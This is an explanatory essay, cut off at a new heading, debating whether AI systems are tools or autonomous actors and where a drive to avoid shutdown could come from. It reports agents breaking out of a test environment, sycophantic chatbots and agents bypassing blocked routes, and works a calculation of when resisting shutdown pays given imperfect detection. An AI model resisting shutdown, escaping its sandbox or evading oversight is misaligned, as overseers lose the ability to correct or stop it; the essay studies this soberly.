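# Are machines tools or autonomous actors? Survival drives, dependence and the fragility of technological society

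## The toaster comparison and the reply from dependence

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does work that would otherwise require human intelligence, such as writing, programming or reading a medical scan. Many people regard it as a tool, which serves its user's purposes and pursues none of its own. Others think that some AI systems already choose their own steps toward an end, and that a capable enough system might act to stop people from shutting it down. An older worry, which does not depend on what goes on inside the machine, is that a society can come to rely on a tool so heavily that giving it up would cause serious harm.

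Marc Andreessen's essay *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023) is a much-quoted statement of the tool view. Andreessen co-founded the web browser company Netscape and is a partner in a venture capital firm that funds AI companies, so he has a financial interest in the answer. Shin (2023) reported in *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote ‘Why AI will save the world’* that he wrote the essay because he thought a "hysterical freakout" about AI had reached lawmakers. Andreessen calls the idea that AI will decide to kill humanity a "category error". He argues that animals and people are "primed by billions of years of evolution" to fight for survival, whereas AI is mathematics and code that people build, own and control. In his view, AI has no wants or goals because it is not alive, and it "is not going to come alive any more than your toaster will".

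He explained his reasoning later that month in Stratechery's *An Interview with Marc Andreessen about AI and How You Change the World*. He told the interviewer, Ben Thompson, that evolution works through conflict, so every evolved species carries a readiness for conflict in its genes. He argued that machine intelligence did not evolve but "has what we design into it", and he sees no drive for conquest in that design.

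Andreessen does not number his steps, and he is mostly arguing about murder rather than about off switches. Put more generally, the argument goes like this:

1. AI is a made thing that did not evolve.
2. A thing that did not evolve has no survival drive, meaning a standing tendency to keep itself in operation.
3. A thing with no survival drive will not resist when people switch it off.
4. A thing that does not resist stays under human control.

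If all four claims are true, AI stays under human control. Anyone who rejects that conclusion has to say which claim is false, and Andreessen's opponents do not all pick the same one.

### Language models and AI agents

The systems at issue are mostly language models, the programs on which chatbots such as ChatGPT are built. A language model takes a stretch of text and calculates how likely each possible word, or piece of a word, is to come next. To write, it picks a likely piece, adds it to the text and calculates again. The calculation uses billions of numbers, called weights, which nobody chooses by hand. Developers start with random weights and have a computer adjust them repeatedly to make the real next word more probable across an enormous quantity of human writing. They then train the model further by rewarding answers they judge correct or helpful, which changes the weights again.

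The first premise is true, since a language model is a made thing. Andreessen was still arguing in *AI and Accelerationism with Marc Andreessen* (2025), a conversation with James Ellis, that AI is best understood as code. But the phrase about what "we design into it" fits a toaster better than a language model. The designer of a toaster can point to the spring that makes the bread pop up. The designers of a language model write the training procedure, and the behaviour that results from training sometimes surprises them. This does not show that the model has a survival drive, but it does mean that nobody can rule one out by inspecting its design.

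A language model on its own only produces text. An AI agent is a model with access to software or machinery, which lets it carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. The model receives a goal and writes a command, such as one to open a file or run a test. Ordinary software executes the command and adds the result to the text the model reads. The model then writes the next command, and this continues until it reports that it has finished or a person steps in.

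Developers partly determine how often a person steps in. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) defines an agent's autonomy as how far it is designed to act without user involvement, and ranks agents by the user's role, from operator to observer. It argues that developers can set this level deliberately and need not raise it as the agent becomes more capable. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of agents in use at the end of 2025, covers only systems that can do most of their tasks independently, though they may still need a person for critical decisions.

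By late 2026 such agents do a good deal of skilled work. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, reports that its agents finish 46% of delegated research tasks that would take a human two to four hours, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks that take researchers* (2026). The agents themselves may need far less or far more time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* also measures tasks by human time. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimates how long a human expert needs for each task, fits a curve relating an agent's chance of success to that time, and finds the task length at which the agent has a 50% chance of success.

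AI agents perform unevenly. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software engineering*, reports that they fail three quarters of complex coding tasks involving inference (running a finished model), and that some researchers spend as much as $23,000 a day on coding agents. OpenAI maintains that "humans are still central to AI development".

### Critics who expect a survival drive

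Some critics attack the second premise. They argue that although evolution gave animals a survival drive, such a drive could also have another source. A model that learns from the writings of people, who nearly all want to go on living, might pick up the tendency from them. If so, the fact that AI did not evolve would not show that it lacks a survival drive.

Other critics go after the third premise. Suppose a machine has no standing attachment to its own operation at all. It might still block a shutdown halfway through a job, because a machine that is off does not finish the job. Staying on would then be an instrumental goal, something pursued because it helps to reach another goal. (If the same reasoning applied to nearly every job, the machine would have a standing tendency to stay on, and by the definition above that already counts as a survival drive. The objection would then belong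 with the second premise.)

Andreessen answered this line of thought when Thompson raised the "paperclip problem". In that thought experiment, a supremely capable AI whose only goal is making paperclips outwits everyone who tries to stop it and turns the world, including people, into paperclips. The story depends on what its defenders call orthogonality, the idea that a system's capability and its goals can vary independently. Andreessen finds this incoherent because he thinks a machine clever enough to evade every control would not be so stupid as to care only about paperclips. He also pointed out that the chatbots of 2023 could already reason well about moral questions.

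Thompson replied well by asking whether Andreessen's own position was also a form of orthogonality, since Andreessen imagines a machine far more intelligent than people but with no will. Andreessen compared orthogonality to the Marxist theory of false consciousness and went back to moral reasoning, which did not answer the question. He could have said that intelligence rules out silly goals without supplying any goal of its own. That position is at least consistent, but it needs a reason why intelligence would rule out some goals and yet supply none. Skill in moral argument is also weak evidence of how a machine or a person will behave.

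Thompson also asked Andreessen what finding would change his mind. Andreessen pointed to existing systems: "Are they seizing control of their computers and declaring themselves emperor of earth?" He deserves some credit for naming a test, given how much he complains that the other side has none. But the test is very coarse. It would detect only a machine that had more or less taken over already, and would miss an agent that quietly disabled its own shutdown command. By 2026 he was saying that AI had reached human-level general intelligence about three months earlier, as Hale (2026) reported in *‘We crossed that about 3 months ago'*. If he is right, AI has become highly capable without trying to seize power in this way. This slightly supports the toaster argument, but doesn't settle whether machines might resist control in subtler ways.

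### The reply from dependence

The other reply needs none of this. It can grant that AI did not evolve, has no survival drive and will never resist an off switch:

1. People adopt useful tools widely.
2. Wide adoption removes the alternatives, because old skills fade and old equipment goes to the scrapyard.
3. When a tool has no alternatives, people cannot switch it off at a bearable cost.
4. So people can lose control of a tool that wants nothing.

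The reply from dependence denies the last premise of the toaster argument, that whatever does not resist stays under human control. The idea behind the reply is older than AI. A form of it appears in Samuel Butler's 1863 letter on machines and in the passage by Theodore Kaczynski, the American terrorist, that the computer scientist Bill Joy quoted in 2000.

Electricity is a fair test case because Andreessen himself ranks AI "on par with electricity and microchips", and probably above them. A power grid has no drive to keep running, and its operators can shut it down by opening the breakers. Yet no modern government could turn off its country's electricity for a month, because hospitals and other essential services depend on it. People can safely unplug a toaster because it has no drive to stay on and because they can use a grill instead. Only the first reason applies to a power grid, which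 has no ready substitute.

Andreessen's own essay contains much of the reply's opening premise. He expects vendors, out of greed, to cut prices until "everyone gets the thing", and he calls AI "highly likely to be the control layer for everything in the world". Three years later, his firm's summary of his conversation with Joe Rogan, *Marc Andreessen on AI, California, and the Future of America* (2026), described AI as moving "from novelty to infrastructure". Andreessen welcomes the spread of AI. When he calls it a control layer, he is warning that a small group of people will decide what AI may say and do.

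He does not say that the alternatives will disappear, and the furious competition he forecasts among AI companies gives some reason to think they won't, since a business that drops one supplier can go to another. But this competition preserves alternatives to a particular product, not to AI itself. If every product shares a flaw, or a government decides to pause the technology as a whole, a choice of vendors does not help, and people would need some way to do the work without AI.

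The reply also has weaknesses, because its premises are generalisations and each has exceptions. Pocket calculators spread everywhere, for example, but people can still do sums on paper, if slowly. Dependence in the strict sense means that losing a tool leaves its users worse off than before they adopted it, because earlier skills or substitutes have gone. A bill of $23,000 a day shows that a researcher finds agents valuable, but it does not show dependence in this sense, since most of these researchers wrote code by hand a few years ago and presumably still could. *The Promise and Challenges of AI Agents for Businesses* (Miley, 2026) still described autonomous agents as a "coming wave" at the end of November 2026, so for many ordinary companies the alternatives have had little time to disappear.

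The reply also has a gap in its logic, because it uses "control" in a different sense. In the toaster argument, people control a machine if it does what they tell it to, whereas in the reply they control it only if they could in practice do without it. Even if stopping a machine would do unbearable harm, a loss of control follows only if people do not fully control what they cannot bear to stop. Andreessen could reject that premise, since a country that cannot live without electricity still sets the tariffs, repairs the lines and decides where to build the next power station. That seems right, but the country has lost one power, the power to stop, and how much this matters depends on how likely it is that the technology will need to be stopped. A grid rarely will, but the chance is harder to dismiss for a system whose behaviour emerges from training and can surprise its makers. This is one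 place where the argument about dependence connects with the argument about machine motives.

### Acting, self-preservation and feeling

Calling a system "just a tool" is a problem partly because it gives one answer to three questions whose answers can differ: whether the system acts on its own, whether it tends to preserve itself, and whether it feels anything.

An AI agent that spends an afternoon debugging a program, choosing each command based on the last result, is acting fairly autonomously, but it may stop as soon as someone ends the job. A computer worm, a malicious program that copies itself from machine to machine, is nearly the opposite. It follows a fixed script and decides almost nothing, but it persists because another copy can replace one that an administrator deletes, though nobody thinks the worm feels anything about being deleted.

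Andreessen's claim that AI "doesn't want" conflates these questions. It could mean that AI has no felt desires, which may well be true but is very hard to check. It could also mean that AI does not pursue anything, which seems false of an agent that tries one repair after another until a test passes, at least in the thin sense in which a chess program tries to win. His reason, that AI is not alive, is relevant at most to felt desire, because whether a machine pursues things depends on what it does.

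The dispute over control does not depend on whether AI has feelings. The toaster argument and the objections to it depend on whether AI resists being switched off, and a machine that blocks its own shutdown causes its operator the same trouble whether or not it has an inner life. The reply from dependence does not require any resistance. Feelings would matter to a separate moral question, whether switching a system off could wrong it. People's beliefs about those feelings can still make a system harder to withdraw, because users who have grown attached to a chatbot may object loudly when its maker retires it. Their distress is then part of the withdrawal cost, the total loss between switching a system off and having a working replacement, even if they are wrong to think the chatbot has feelings.

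## What separates a tool from an autonomous actor

An autonomous actor, or agent, is a system that selects its own actions over time in pursuit of some end, and systems can do this to varying degrees. A tool is something that serves only its user's purposes. A system can be both, because it can choose its own steps toward a goal that its user set. An AI agent that spends a day fixing a program at someone's request does this, so it fits both definitions reasonably well.

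Philosophers and computer scientists have drawn the line between tools and autonomous actors in at least five places. The easiest way to compare them is to apply each to the same examples: a hammer, a toaster, a thermostat, a chess program, a chatbot, an AI agent working for a day on software, and a dog.

### Five ways to draw the line

One way to distinguish tools from autonomous actors is by whose purposes they serve. *Should Machines Be Tools or Tool-Users?* (Bruiger, 2018) judges this by what a thing produces. An organism mainly produces itself, by growing, repairing itself and reproducing, whereas people design a tool to produce something else that is useful to them. Bruiger argues that until a machine maintains and defines itself as an organism does, it expresses only its programmers' priorities, and talk about its goals is shorthand for theirs. By this standard, everything from a hammer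 to an AI agent is a tool, but a dog is not, even one trained to obey its owner.

A language model's priorities come from its training and can differ from what its developers intended. A model that flatters its users when its developers wanted honesty isn't expressing its programmers' priorities, but it isn't a self-maintaining organism either, so Bruiger's division has no obvious place for it.

Computer scientists faced this question in the 1990s, when "agent" became a popular word for software. Franklin and Graesser (1996), in *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?*, compared about ten definitions and found that one, from a leading textbook, was loose enough to cover every program. They proposed that an autonomous agent is part of an environment, senses it and acts on it over time "in pursuit of its own agenda", and thereby affects what it senses later.

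A payroll program fails Franklin and Graesser's test because its output doesn't normally change what it reads next, and because it runs once and then "goes into a coma". A thermostat passes, since the heat it calls for changes the temperature it reads. Franklin and Graesser noticed this and accepted it as a risk of defining the term at all. The phrase "its own agenda" is broader than it sounds, because they include goals that somebody else designed in. An AI agent therefore passes easily. So does a chess program during a game, because each move changes the position it must respond to next. A toaster on a simple timer fails because it senses nothing. A chatbot is harder to classify, because answering one question is much like a payroll run, while a long conversation is more like a chess game.

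The philosopher Daniel Dennett took a different approach, which he called the intentional stance. Taking this stance toward a thing means supposing that it has beliefs and goals, and predicting that it will do whatever makes sense given them. The stance is worth taking when it predicts better than knowledge of how the thing works, or with far less effort. For example, anyone can predict that a good chess program will take an undefended queen, but hardly anyone could work that out from its code. By contrast, saying that a thermostat "wants" the room at 20 degrees adds nothing to what its dial already shows. By this test, the stance is worth taking toward the chatbot, the AI agent and the dog. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a study of AI agents with access to email and a computer's command line, cites Dennett when it uses words such as "believed" and "refused", and means by them only what the agents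 observably did or reported.

Dennett (2019) also applied a much stricter test for agency. In *Will AI Achieve Consciousness?*, he denied that the AI systems of the time were agents at all, because they could not be "moved by reasons", a phrase he took from Immanuel Kant. Kant thought that everything in nature behaves according to laws, but that a rational being can also act because it recognises a reason to. A chess program is a good candidate for the intentional stance, but it fails this stricter test because nobody can persuade it to give up a bad opening by explaining why the opening is bad.

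Dennett's main example, IBM's Watson, won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* but had no general ability to hold a conversation. A chatbot in 2026 will often correct its answer when a user points out a mistake, but it may also change a correct answer when the user merely insists. *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (Mirsky, 2025) mentions a version of ChatGPT so agreeable that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called it "too sycophanty and annoying". To show that a chatbot responds to reasons, somebody would have to show that good arguments change its answers much more reliably than persistence does, and even then a follower of Kant might want more. A dog fails this test more clearly, because its owner can train it but can't persuade it with arguments.

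The most demanding criterion comes from researchers who study simple living things. Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde (2009), in *Defining Agency*, set three conditions that a system must meet together:

- **Individuality:** the system marks itself off from its surroundings, so that no observer has to decide where it begins and ends.
- **Interactional asymmetry:** the system is an active source of what happens between it and its environment.
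- **Normativity:** the system regulates that interaction by norms it generates itself, so that it can succeed or fail by its own standard.

"Defining Agency" uses borderline cases to show why an agent must be an individual, be the source of its activity, and act by its own norms. A person with a Parkinson's tremor is an individual and the source of the movement, but the movement follows no norm. A kitten warmed by its mother is an individual and gets what it needs by its own norms, but the mother is the source of the activity. A bacterium swimming toward food meets all three conditions.

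The asymmetry condition is the hardest to state exactly, because any two things in contact affect each other. Barandiaran and colleagues write S for the state of the system, E for the state of the environment and Q for the conditions under which they interact. Each then changes in a way that depends on both:

dS/dt = F(S, E; Q)  and  dE/dt = G(S, E; Q)

So far, nothing marks either the system or the environment as the agent. A further relation, Δp = H(S), makes one of them the agent, where p stands for some of the conditions in Q. This relation holds only for a limited time. By changing its own state, the system changes the conditions under which it and the environment interact. Someone who dives off a cliff and someone who slips off it fall in nearly the same way, but only the diver's muscles brought about the change from standing on rock to falling freely.

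Barandiaran and colleagues rule out systems that only satisfy norms imposed from outside, such as a program that maximises a score somebody else has fixed, so the thermostat and the chess program do not qualify. Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) applied the conditions to chatbots in *Transforming Agency*. They concluded that a language model is not an individual in the required sense, because its own activity did not produce it and does not even directly affect it. It also does not generate its own goals, and it partly fails the asymmetry condition because it does not start and sustain its exchanges with the world. They call it a "library-that-talks". An AI agent running unattended for a day does better on asymmetry but still fails the other two conditions. The dog meets all three. Its norms come from having to keep itself alive, although Barandiaran and colleagues insist that something non-living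 could in principle qualify too.

### Where the criteria disagree

| | Purposes of its own | Acts over time on an agenda | Best predicted from beliefs and goals | Moved by reasons | Individual, active source, own norms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hammer | No | No | No | No | No |
| Toaster | No | No | No | No | No |
| Thermostat | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| Chess program | No | Yes, during a game | Yes | No | No |
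| Chatbot | No | Borderline | Yes | Disputed | No |
| AI agent (a day's work) | No | Yes | Yes | Disputed | No |
| Dog | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

Andreessen's toaster fails every test. A thermostat would have supported his point less well. The AI agent doesn't clearly pass any test that the dog clearly fails, though it might pass the one test that the dog does fail. Anyone who defines an actor by its ability to reason will rank a good chatbot above a dog, while anyone who starts from biology will rank a bacterium above both the chatbot and the agent.

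Much of the disagreement arises because some criteria concern where a system's aims come from and others concern how it behaves. Bruiger's criterion and the three conditions of Barandiaran and colleagues depend on the origin of the aims. Franklin and Graesser's definition and the intentional stance depend mostly on behaviour, which is the more urgent concern for someone supervising a machine. If an agent can't open a locked file and starts looking for another way in, its supervisor has the same problem whoever supplied the goal. Barandiaran and colleagues would object that behaviour alone is weak evidence of agency and that one has to study how the system is organised. That is a fair point about what agency is, but it is less useful to the supervisor, who needs to know what the machine will do next.

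It may be a mistake to expect a yes or no answer to whether a machine is an autonomous actor. *Understanding Artificial Agency* (Dung) proposes that each system has a profile made up of its goal-directedness, autonomy, ability to affect the world directly, long-term planning and capacity to act for reasons. On this account, a chess program is strongly goal-directed but has almost no effect on anything beyond the board. An AI agent with a company's passwords may pursue its goal less reliably than the chess program pursues checkmate and still be much more worrying.

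### Scales of autonomy

Engineers now mostly use scales of autonomy rather than a single dividing line. Mirsky adapts the car industry's levels for self-driving vehicles. A factory arm at L0 has no autonomy and repeats its programmed movements even if the part is missing. At L1, a grammar checker supports a person by suggesting corrections but leaves the user to accept them. A robot vacuum cleaner at L2 cleans a room by itself but needs help with a new obstacle. An L3 surgical robot can stitch a wound and decide for itself to call the surgeon when it meets unexpected bleeding. A warehouse robot at L4 works continuously inside a fenced area, and supervisors can override it. The example for L5 is a digital agronomist that plans planting, irrigation and harvesting and revises its long-term strategy without human oversight.

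Even the agronomist still grows crops for someone else. Mirsky assumes that every agent above L0 keeps to a "persistent mission", a goal or set of goals it is there to achieve. An L5 agent may generate and revise goals, but it could leave the mission only by disobeying, which at that level would mean rejecting the mission as a whole. The scale therefore measures how freely an agent chooses its steps, but reveals very little about whose purposes those steps serve. A guide dog has many purposes of its own, yet its work ranks fairly low on the scale. Mirsky places refusing to walk into traffic at L2 and pulling its handler around an obstacle at L3.

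*Agents of Chaos* places its email-and-command-line agents at L2 as well. They could send messages, run commands and manage files, but they did not reliably recognise when a task was beyond them or when to defer to their owner, which L3 requires. Such an agent has earned less trust than the surgical robot, but it acts with less human involvement if its owner leaves it running overnight with full access to a computer. A low level on Mirsky's scale can therefore mean that a system has little freedom, or that it has a good deal of freedom and poor judgement about its own limits.

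*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* avoids this confusion by ranking autonomy only by how much the user is involved. Its example keeps the model, the tools (a web browser, code execution and document writing) and the request the same at every level. The request is to help the user understand the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022. When the user is an operator, the agent suggests search terms, summarises a report when the user clicks a button and offers to complete lines of code. When the user is a collaborator, the agent drafts a plan that the user edits, and they divide the work. The user might do the data analysis and leave the reading to the agent, and can take over the agent's part at any time. When the user is a consultant, the agent plans and carries out the research itself and asks the user for advice. The user can pause it or request changes, but may have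 no way to take over directly. At the two highest levels, the user only approves or observes.

At the lowest of these levels, the model is a tool by nearly anyone's standard. By the middle levels it meets Franklin and Graesser's definition of an agent, although its weights are the same. Franklin and Graesser observed that a spell checker run on a finished document is typically not an agent, whereas one that watches the typing and corrects it as the writer works might well be. Whether a model is a tool therefore depends on what it can reach, how long it runs and who checks its work.

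*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* distinguishes agency, the capacity to carry out intended actions, from autonomy, which depends on how closely people watch the agent. An agent that can use only a calculator has little agency, but it has high autonomy if it runs all day in the background with nobody watching. An agent that has dozens of tools but stops to ask for feedback has high agency and low autonomy.

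Bruiger would doubt that developers are as free to choose as this suggests. He questions whether a machine could exceed human abilities and need no direct supervision without also being fully autonomous, and therefore outside human control. If there is a middle ground, he expects it to be narrow and unstable. From an engineering standpoint, this looks too pessimistic, since a developer can make even a very capable agent ask before each action. But asking takes up the user's time, and saving time is most of the reason for using an agent, so companies will often have a financial reason not to restrict capable agents this way.

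### Lanier's case for "a tool, not a creature"

Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist and virtual reality pioneer, thinks people should call AI a tool however impressive it becomes. In *There Is No A.I.* (The New Yorker, 2023), he says nobody can be sure whether his friends who see a deeper intelligence emerging are right. People can therefore choose how to classify the software, and he thinks "a tool, not a creature" is the most practical choice. He has worked at Microsoft since 2006, according to UnHerd, so he has a stake in the question. He also accepts that people could design and operate this tool badly enough to cause human extinction.

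Lanier objects to describing AI as a mysterious new being because people who think of it that way stop asking how it works and who is responsible for it. He would rather call it a form of social collaboration. In his account, a language model is something like Wikipedia with far more data, combined statistically, and everything in it came from people. When a chatbot behaves manipulatively, he thinks the useful response is to find out which human writing it drew on (perhaps a soap opera) and adjust the inputs. He wants developers to build systems that can trace outputs to their most important human sources, and perhaps pay those people.

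Bart Hawkins Kreps defends Lanier's view in *A fragile frankenstein* (Resilience, 2024) by comparing AI with his cat. The cat has known hunger and fear, and sets out every morning determined to explore. Kreps sees no sign that any AI system will develop a will like that. He may be right, but his comparison is about whether AI has purposes of its own, and it doesn't address the AI agent's conduct.

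The conduct of AI agents is difficult for Lanier's view to explain. The user of an agent sets the task but not the steps, and often can't foresee them. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) recounts how, in July 2026, OpenAI agents being tested on their hacking abilities broke out of the test environment and into another company's systems. Lanier was writing about programs that produced text and pictures, and the Wikipedia comparison suits those fairly well. It suits a long chain of actions less well, because each action responds to circumstances that none of the human contributors wrote about. Tracing the sources might explain an agent's coding style, but I expect it would explain much less about why the agent deleted a particular file.

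Lanier can answer that unpredictability doesn't make something an actor. Dice are unpredictable, and a chainsaw can kick back without warning. His own example of a dangerous tool is the Boeing 737 MAX, which had a feature that automatically corrected the flight path and sometimes counteracted the pilots, causing two mass-casualty crashes. He blames how Boeing handled sales, training and documentation, rather than the technology alone.

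This answer works against a weak version of the objection. A stronger version is that an agent's steps are both hard to foresee and aimed at a goal. A chainsaw that kicks back does not change direction to follow a user who steps aside. An agent may well look for another route when one is blocked, so its operator can't make it safe just by listing the routes and closing them. Even the Boeing feature behaved a little like this, since it kept correcting the flight path while the pilots pulled the other way.

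Lanier's advice is still useful for assigning responsibility, because calling a system a creature makes it easier for its makers to blame the system. It is much less useful for predicting what the system will do. TechCentral.ie, describing a later interview in which he made the same case, remarks that once people reframe AI this way, "technically, nothing changes". The risks don't change either. An operator who hears "tool" and expects the agent to do only what he had in mind will supervise it too loosely.

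### The comparison with employees

An actor can take its tasks from someone else. Companies give tasks to their employees, who are not tools. A manager who asks an accountant to close the books by Friday sets the goal and the deadline, but leaves most of the steps to her and may be surprised by some of them. So the fact that people give AI its tasks does not show that it must be a tool, although some people say it does.

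An AI agent and an accountant both choose the steps of their work, but this doesn't show that the agent is an actor in the way the accountant is, because only the accountant has purposes of her own. She had aims before the company hired her, and she does the books partly because the salary serves them. She can resign if she dislikes an assignment enough, and if the company cancels it, she still has a life to get on with. When a typical AI agent has no assignment, the software doesn't run the model.

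An accountant and an AI also differ in what they have to lose. Dennett once challenged his students to specify a robot that could sign a binding contract on its own behalf rather than its owner's. The obstacle was that no penalty would make the robot's promise credible, even if it understood the clauses. Locking up an AI would barely inconvenience it, and dismantling it would not kill it if somebody had kept a copy of the software. The accountant can make a credible promise because she could lose her job, licence or freedom.

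Companies routinely rely on such penalties. With an AI agent, they instead have to limit what it can access and check what it does, and courts have to find a person to hold responsible when those controls fail. Dennett suggested licensing and bonding the operators of powerful AI systems, much as governments license pharmacists and crane operators, so that insurers would press the makers to look for weaknesses and disclose them.

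## Where a drive to survive could come from

An accountant can make a credible promise because she has something to lose. An AI system would have something comparable to lose only if it tended to protect its own operation, and people disagree about where such a tendency could come from. The main candidates are evolution, a body that has to maintain itself, reasoning from some other goal, imitation of human writing, and competition among AI systems. A machine that lacks one of these, such as evolution, could still get a survival drive from another.

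### Evolution

The neuroscientist Anthony Zador and Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, made much the same argument four years before Andreessen, with more biology. Their Scientific American article *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019) argues that natural selection favoured intelligence in animals because it helped them survive and reproduce, as horns and sharp claws did. Survival was already an instinctive goal in even the simplest organisms. AI systems never went through natural selection and so "did not need to evolve a survival instinct". Zador and LeCun conclude that intelligence and survival are "decoupled" in AI, and that intelligence can serve whatever goals people set for it.

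In *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating*, the psychologist Steven Pinker (2015) defines intelligence as the ability to find new means to a goal, and says the goal itself comes from somewhere else: "Being smart is not the same as wanting something." He asks why an AI system would want to disable its safeguards.

Much of the evidence in both essays concerns dominance rather than survival. Zador and LeCun point out that female Asian elephants live in cooperative groups without clear hierarchies, and that dominance-seeking seems to be linked more to testosterone than to intelligence. Pinker suggests that AI might develop "along female lines", able to solve problems but with no desire to dominate. These examples are decent evidence that an intelligent creature need not want to dominate others. But elephants that don't seek dominance still try to stay alive, and an off switch threatens a machine's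 operation rather than its rank. The philosopher Maarten Boudry repeats Pinker's point about women in an essay for Human Progress, but concedes in a footnote that women are "still very much driven by an instinct for self-preservation".

Like Andreessen's version, the argument also has to show that only evolution can produce a survival drive. Aeroplanes fly although they did not evolve as birds did, so a trait that evolved in animals can have another origin in machines. Zador and LeCun could fairly reply that anyone who expects a survival drive in a machine should say what would cause it. Their own principle that intelligence can serve any goal helps to answer this, because a machine could have a goal that it cannot reach while it is off, and so a reason to stay on.

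Pinker was confident in safeguards because he thought human-level AI was still "the standard 15-to-25 years away" and that slow progress would leave plenty of time to learn from each step. Progress since then has been much faster than he expected, which weakens his case for relaxing but doesn't affect his claim that intelligence and goals are separate.

### A body that has to maintain itself

Ezequiel Di Paolo, a cognitive scientist who co-wrote "Defining Agency", thinks a machine could care about its survival only if it had something like a living body. He follows the enactive approach, which holds that minds grow out of what living things do to stay alive. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* sets out his reasoning, which begins with a single cell.

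Chemical reactions inside a cell make the cell's own parts, including the membrane that holds the reactions together. The biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela called this self-production "autopoiesis". In 2005 Di Paolo pointed out that a cell must be open to its surroundings to take in the matter and energy it needs to produce itself, but must also close itself off to remain a separate thing. It can't do both completely, so it keeps adjusting what passes through the membrane according to its condition. If the balance goes wrong, the cell falls apart, so some things are good or bad for it.

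An AI system that cared about survival "would have to have a body", Di Paolo told the magazine. The body need not be humanoid, but its parts would have to depend on one another and on the outside world, so precariously that "nothing is guaranteed". He imagines a robot that loses its skills if it doesn't use them but can overheat if it does. If someone gave it a job, it might ask whether the job could wait until tomorrow. Language models have no such stake in what they do, because giving a wrong answer does not damage them.

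Di Paolo says that a machine with a real stake in its own existence would put existing ahead of any task people gave it, so survival couldn't be just a subgoal. The obvious objection is that the dispute over control is about how machines behave, and a machine could block every shutdown until it finishes its work without caring whether it exists.

Di Paolo can fairly reply that the two kinds of machine would behave differently. His robot would turn down work to protect itself. A machine that stays on only as a means to an end would wear itself out if that got the job done, and would have no reason to resist being shut down once the job was finished. His account therefore gives good grounds for expecting that current AI systems won't protect themselves for their own sake, but much weaker grounds for expecting that they will never interfere with a shutdown.

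### Staying on as a means to another goal

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in *The basic AI drives* (2008) that advanced AI systems of any design would tend to develop certain "drives", meaning tendencies present "unless explicitly counteracted". One is self-preservation, which he illustrated in *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) with a chess robot whose only goal is to win as many games as possible against good players. Roboticists often tell nervous onlookers, "We can always unplug it!" But an unplugged robot wins no games, so a robot that calculates which actions lead to the most wins will prefer actions that keep it plugged in. Because its goal gives no weight to human life, it might even kill a roboticist who kept trying to unplug it.

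The philosopher Nick Bostrom generalised this as instrumental convergence, according to LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives*. A few intermediate goals, such as staying in operation and acquiring resources, help with almost any final goal, so very different systems should pursue them. The computer scientist Stuart Russell illustrated the point with a robot that can't fetch the coffee if it's dead. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on AI, told Quanta Magazine that any sufficiently intelligent agent that can create subgoals "will realize that it needs to survive".

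A short calculation shows how the reasoning works. Suppose that finishing a task is worth 1 to the system and failing to finish it is worth 0. If the system leaves its off switch alone, there is a probability q that someone will stop it before it finishes, so leaving the switch alone is worth 1 − q on average. Suppose also that it can make sure of finishing by avoiding shutdown, at a cost of k. That option is worth 1 − k. Avoiding shutdown pays when

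1 − k > 1 − q, which is the same as q > k.

A machine's task might be worth 1 if it is finished and 0 if the machine is shut down first. If the chance of shutdown is 30% and avoiding it reduces the task's value by 0.05, avoidance is worth 0.95 and leaving the switch alone is worth 0.70. If the chance is only 2%, leaving the switch alone is better, at 0.98. The calculation includes the value of the task but no separate value for survival.

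It also shows which systems deserve the most attention. A longer task gives people more time to interrupt it, which raises q, while more skill or wider access to computers lowers k. Both changes apply far more to an AI agent that works all day with a company's passwords than to a chatbot that answers one question.

Boudry thinks the argument relies on an ambiguity in the word "goal". His *What Does AI Want?* distinguishes the drives of evolved creatures, which persist in every situation, from the narrow targets of computer programs. In the Human Progress essay, he observes that no chess engine resists a reboot when it is about to deliver checkmate. He says developers should always give AI systems conditional, time-bounded goals, so that a system pursues a task only while it is running and always subject to further instructions. They might also add a clause that sets a system's reward to zero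 if it resists shutdown.

The fact that an ordinary chess engine doesn't resist shutdown does not show what a system able to resist would do, because the engine chooses only among legal moves, and none of them affects its power supply. Putting a time limit on a system's goal doesn't fully remove the incentive to avoid shutdown, because a goal that expires on Friday can still give the system a reason to stay on until then.

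A better remedy is to make the goal conditional, so that stopping on command counts as success. The system then loses nothing by being shut down and has no reason to resist. It is hard to give a language model such a goal, because its developers shape its behaviour through rewards instead of writing its goals down. Suppose they withhold the reward whenever they catch the model resisting, and they catch it with probability d. Avoiding shutdown would be worth 1 − d − k to a system that maximised this reward, so it would do better by resisting when q > k + d. Reliable detection would remove the incentive to resist, which might remain if the developers caught resistance only some of the time.

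Boudry and Omohundro disagree less than their tone suggests. Omohundro said these tendencies appear unless someone counteracts them, and Boudry proposes a way to do that. The two differ mainly on how much work that would take.

Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, raises a different objection, that instrumental convergence rests on "an assumption about the way intelligence works that isn't really correct". She told Quanta Magazine that someone sent for a cup of coffee does not try to accumulate all the world's resources and make sure nobody can stop him.

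People do protect their errands in small ways, such as looking both ways before they cross the road. They don't go to extremes because they care about many things besides coffee, and extreme measures would harm those things. Omohundro's chess robot cares only about chess, so he could accept Mitchell's description of people and still worry about the robot. But her objection counts against Hinton's claim that any sufficiently intelligent agent will reason this way. A language model may have learned people's sense of proportion along with their grammar, in which case it would not behave much like an agent that maximises a single score.

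Another reason the person on the coffee errand is easy to stop is that he is trying to give his friend what she wants, and the coffee is only his best guess at what that is. If she calls out that she has changed her mind, he turns around.

### The off-switch game

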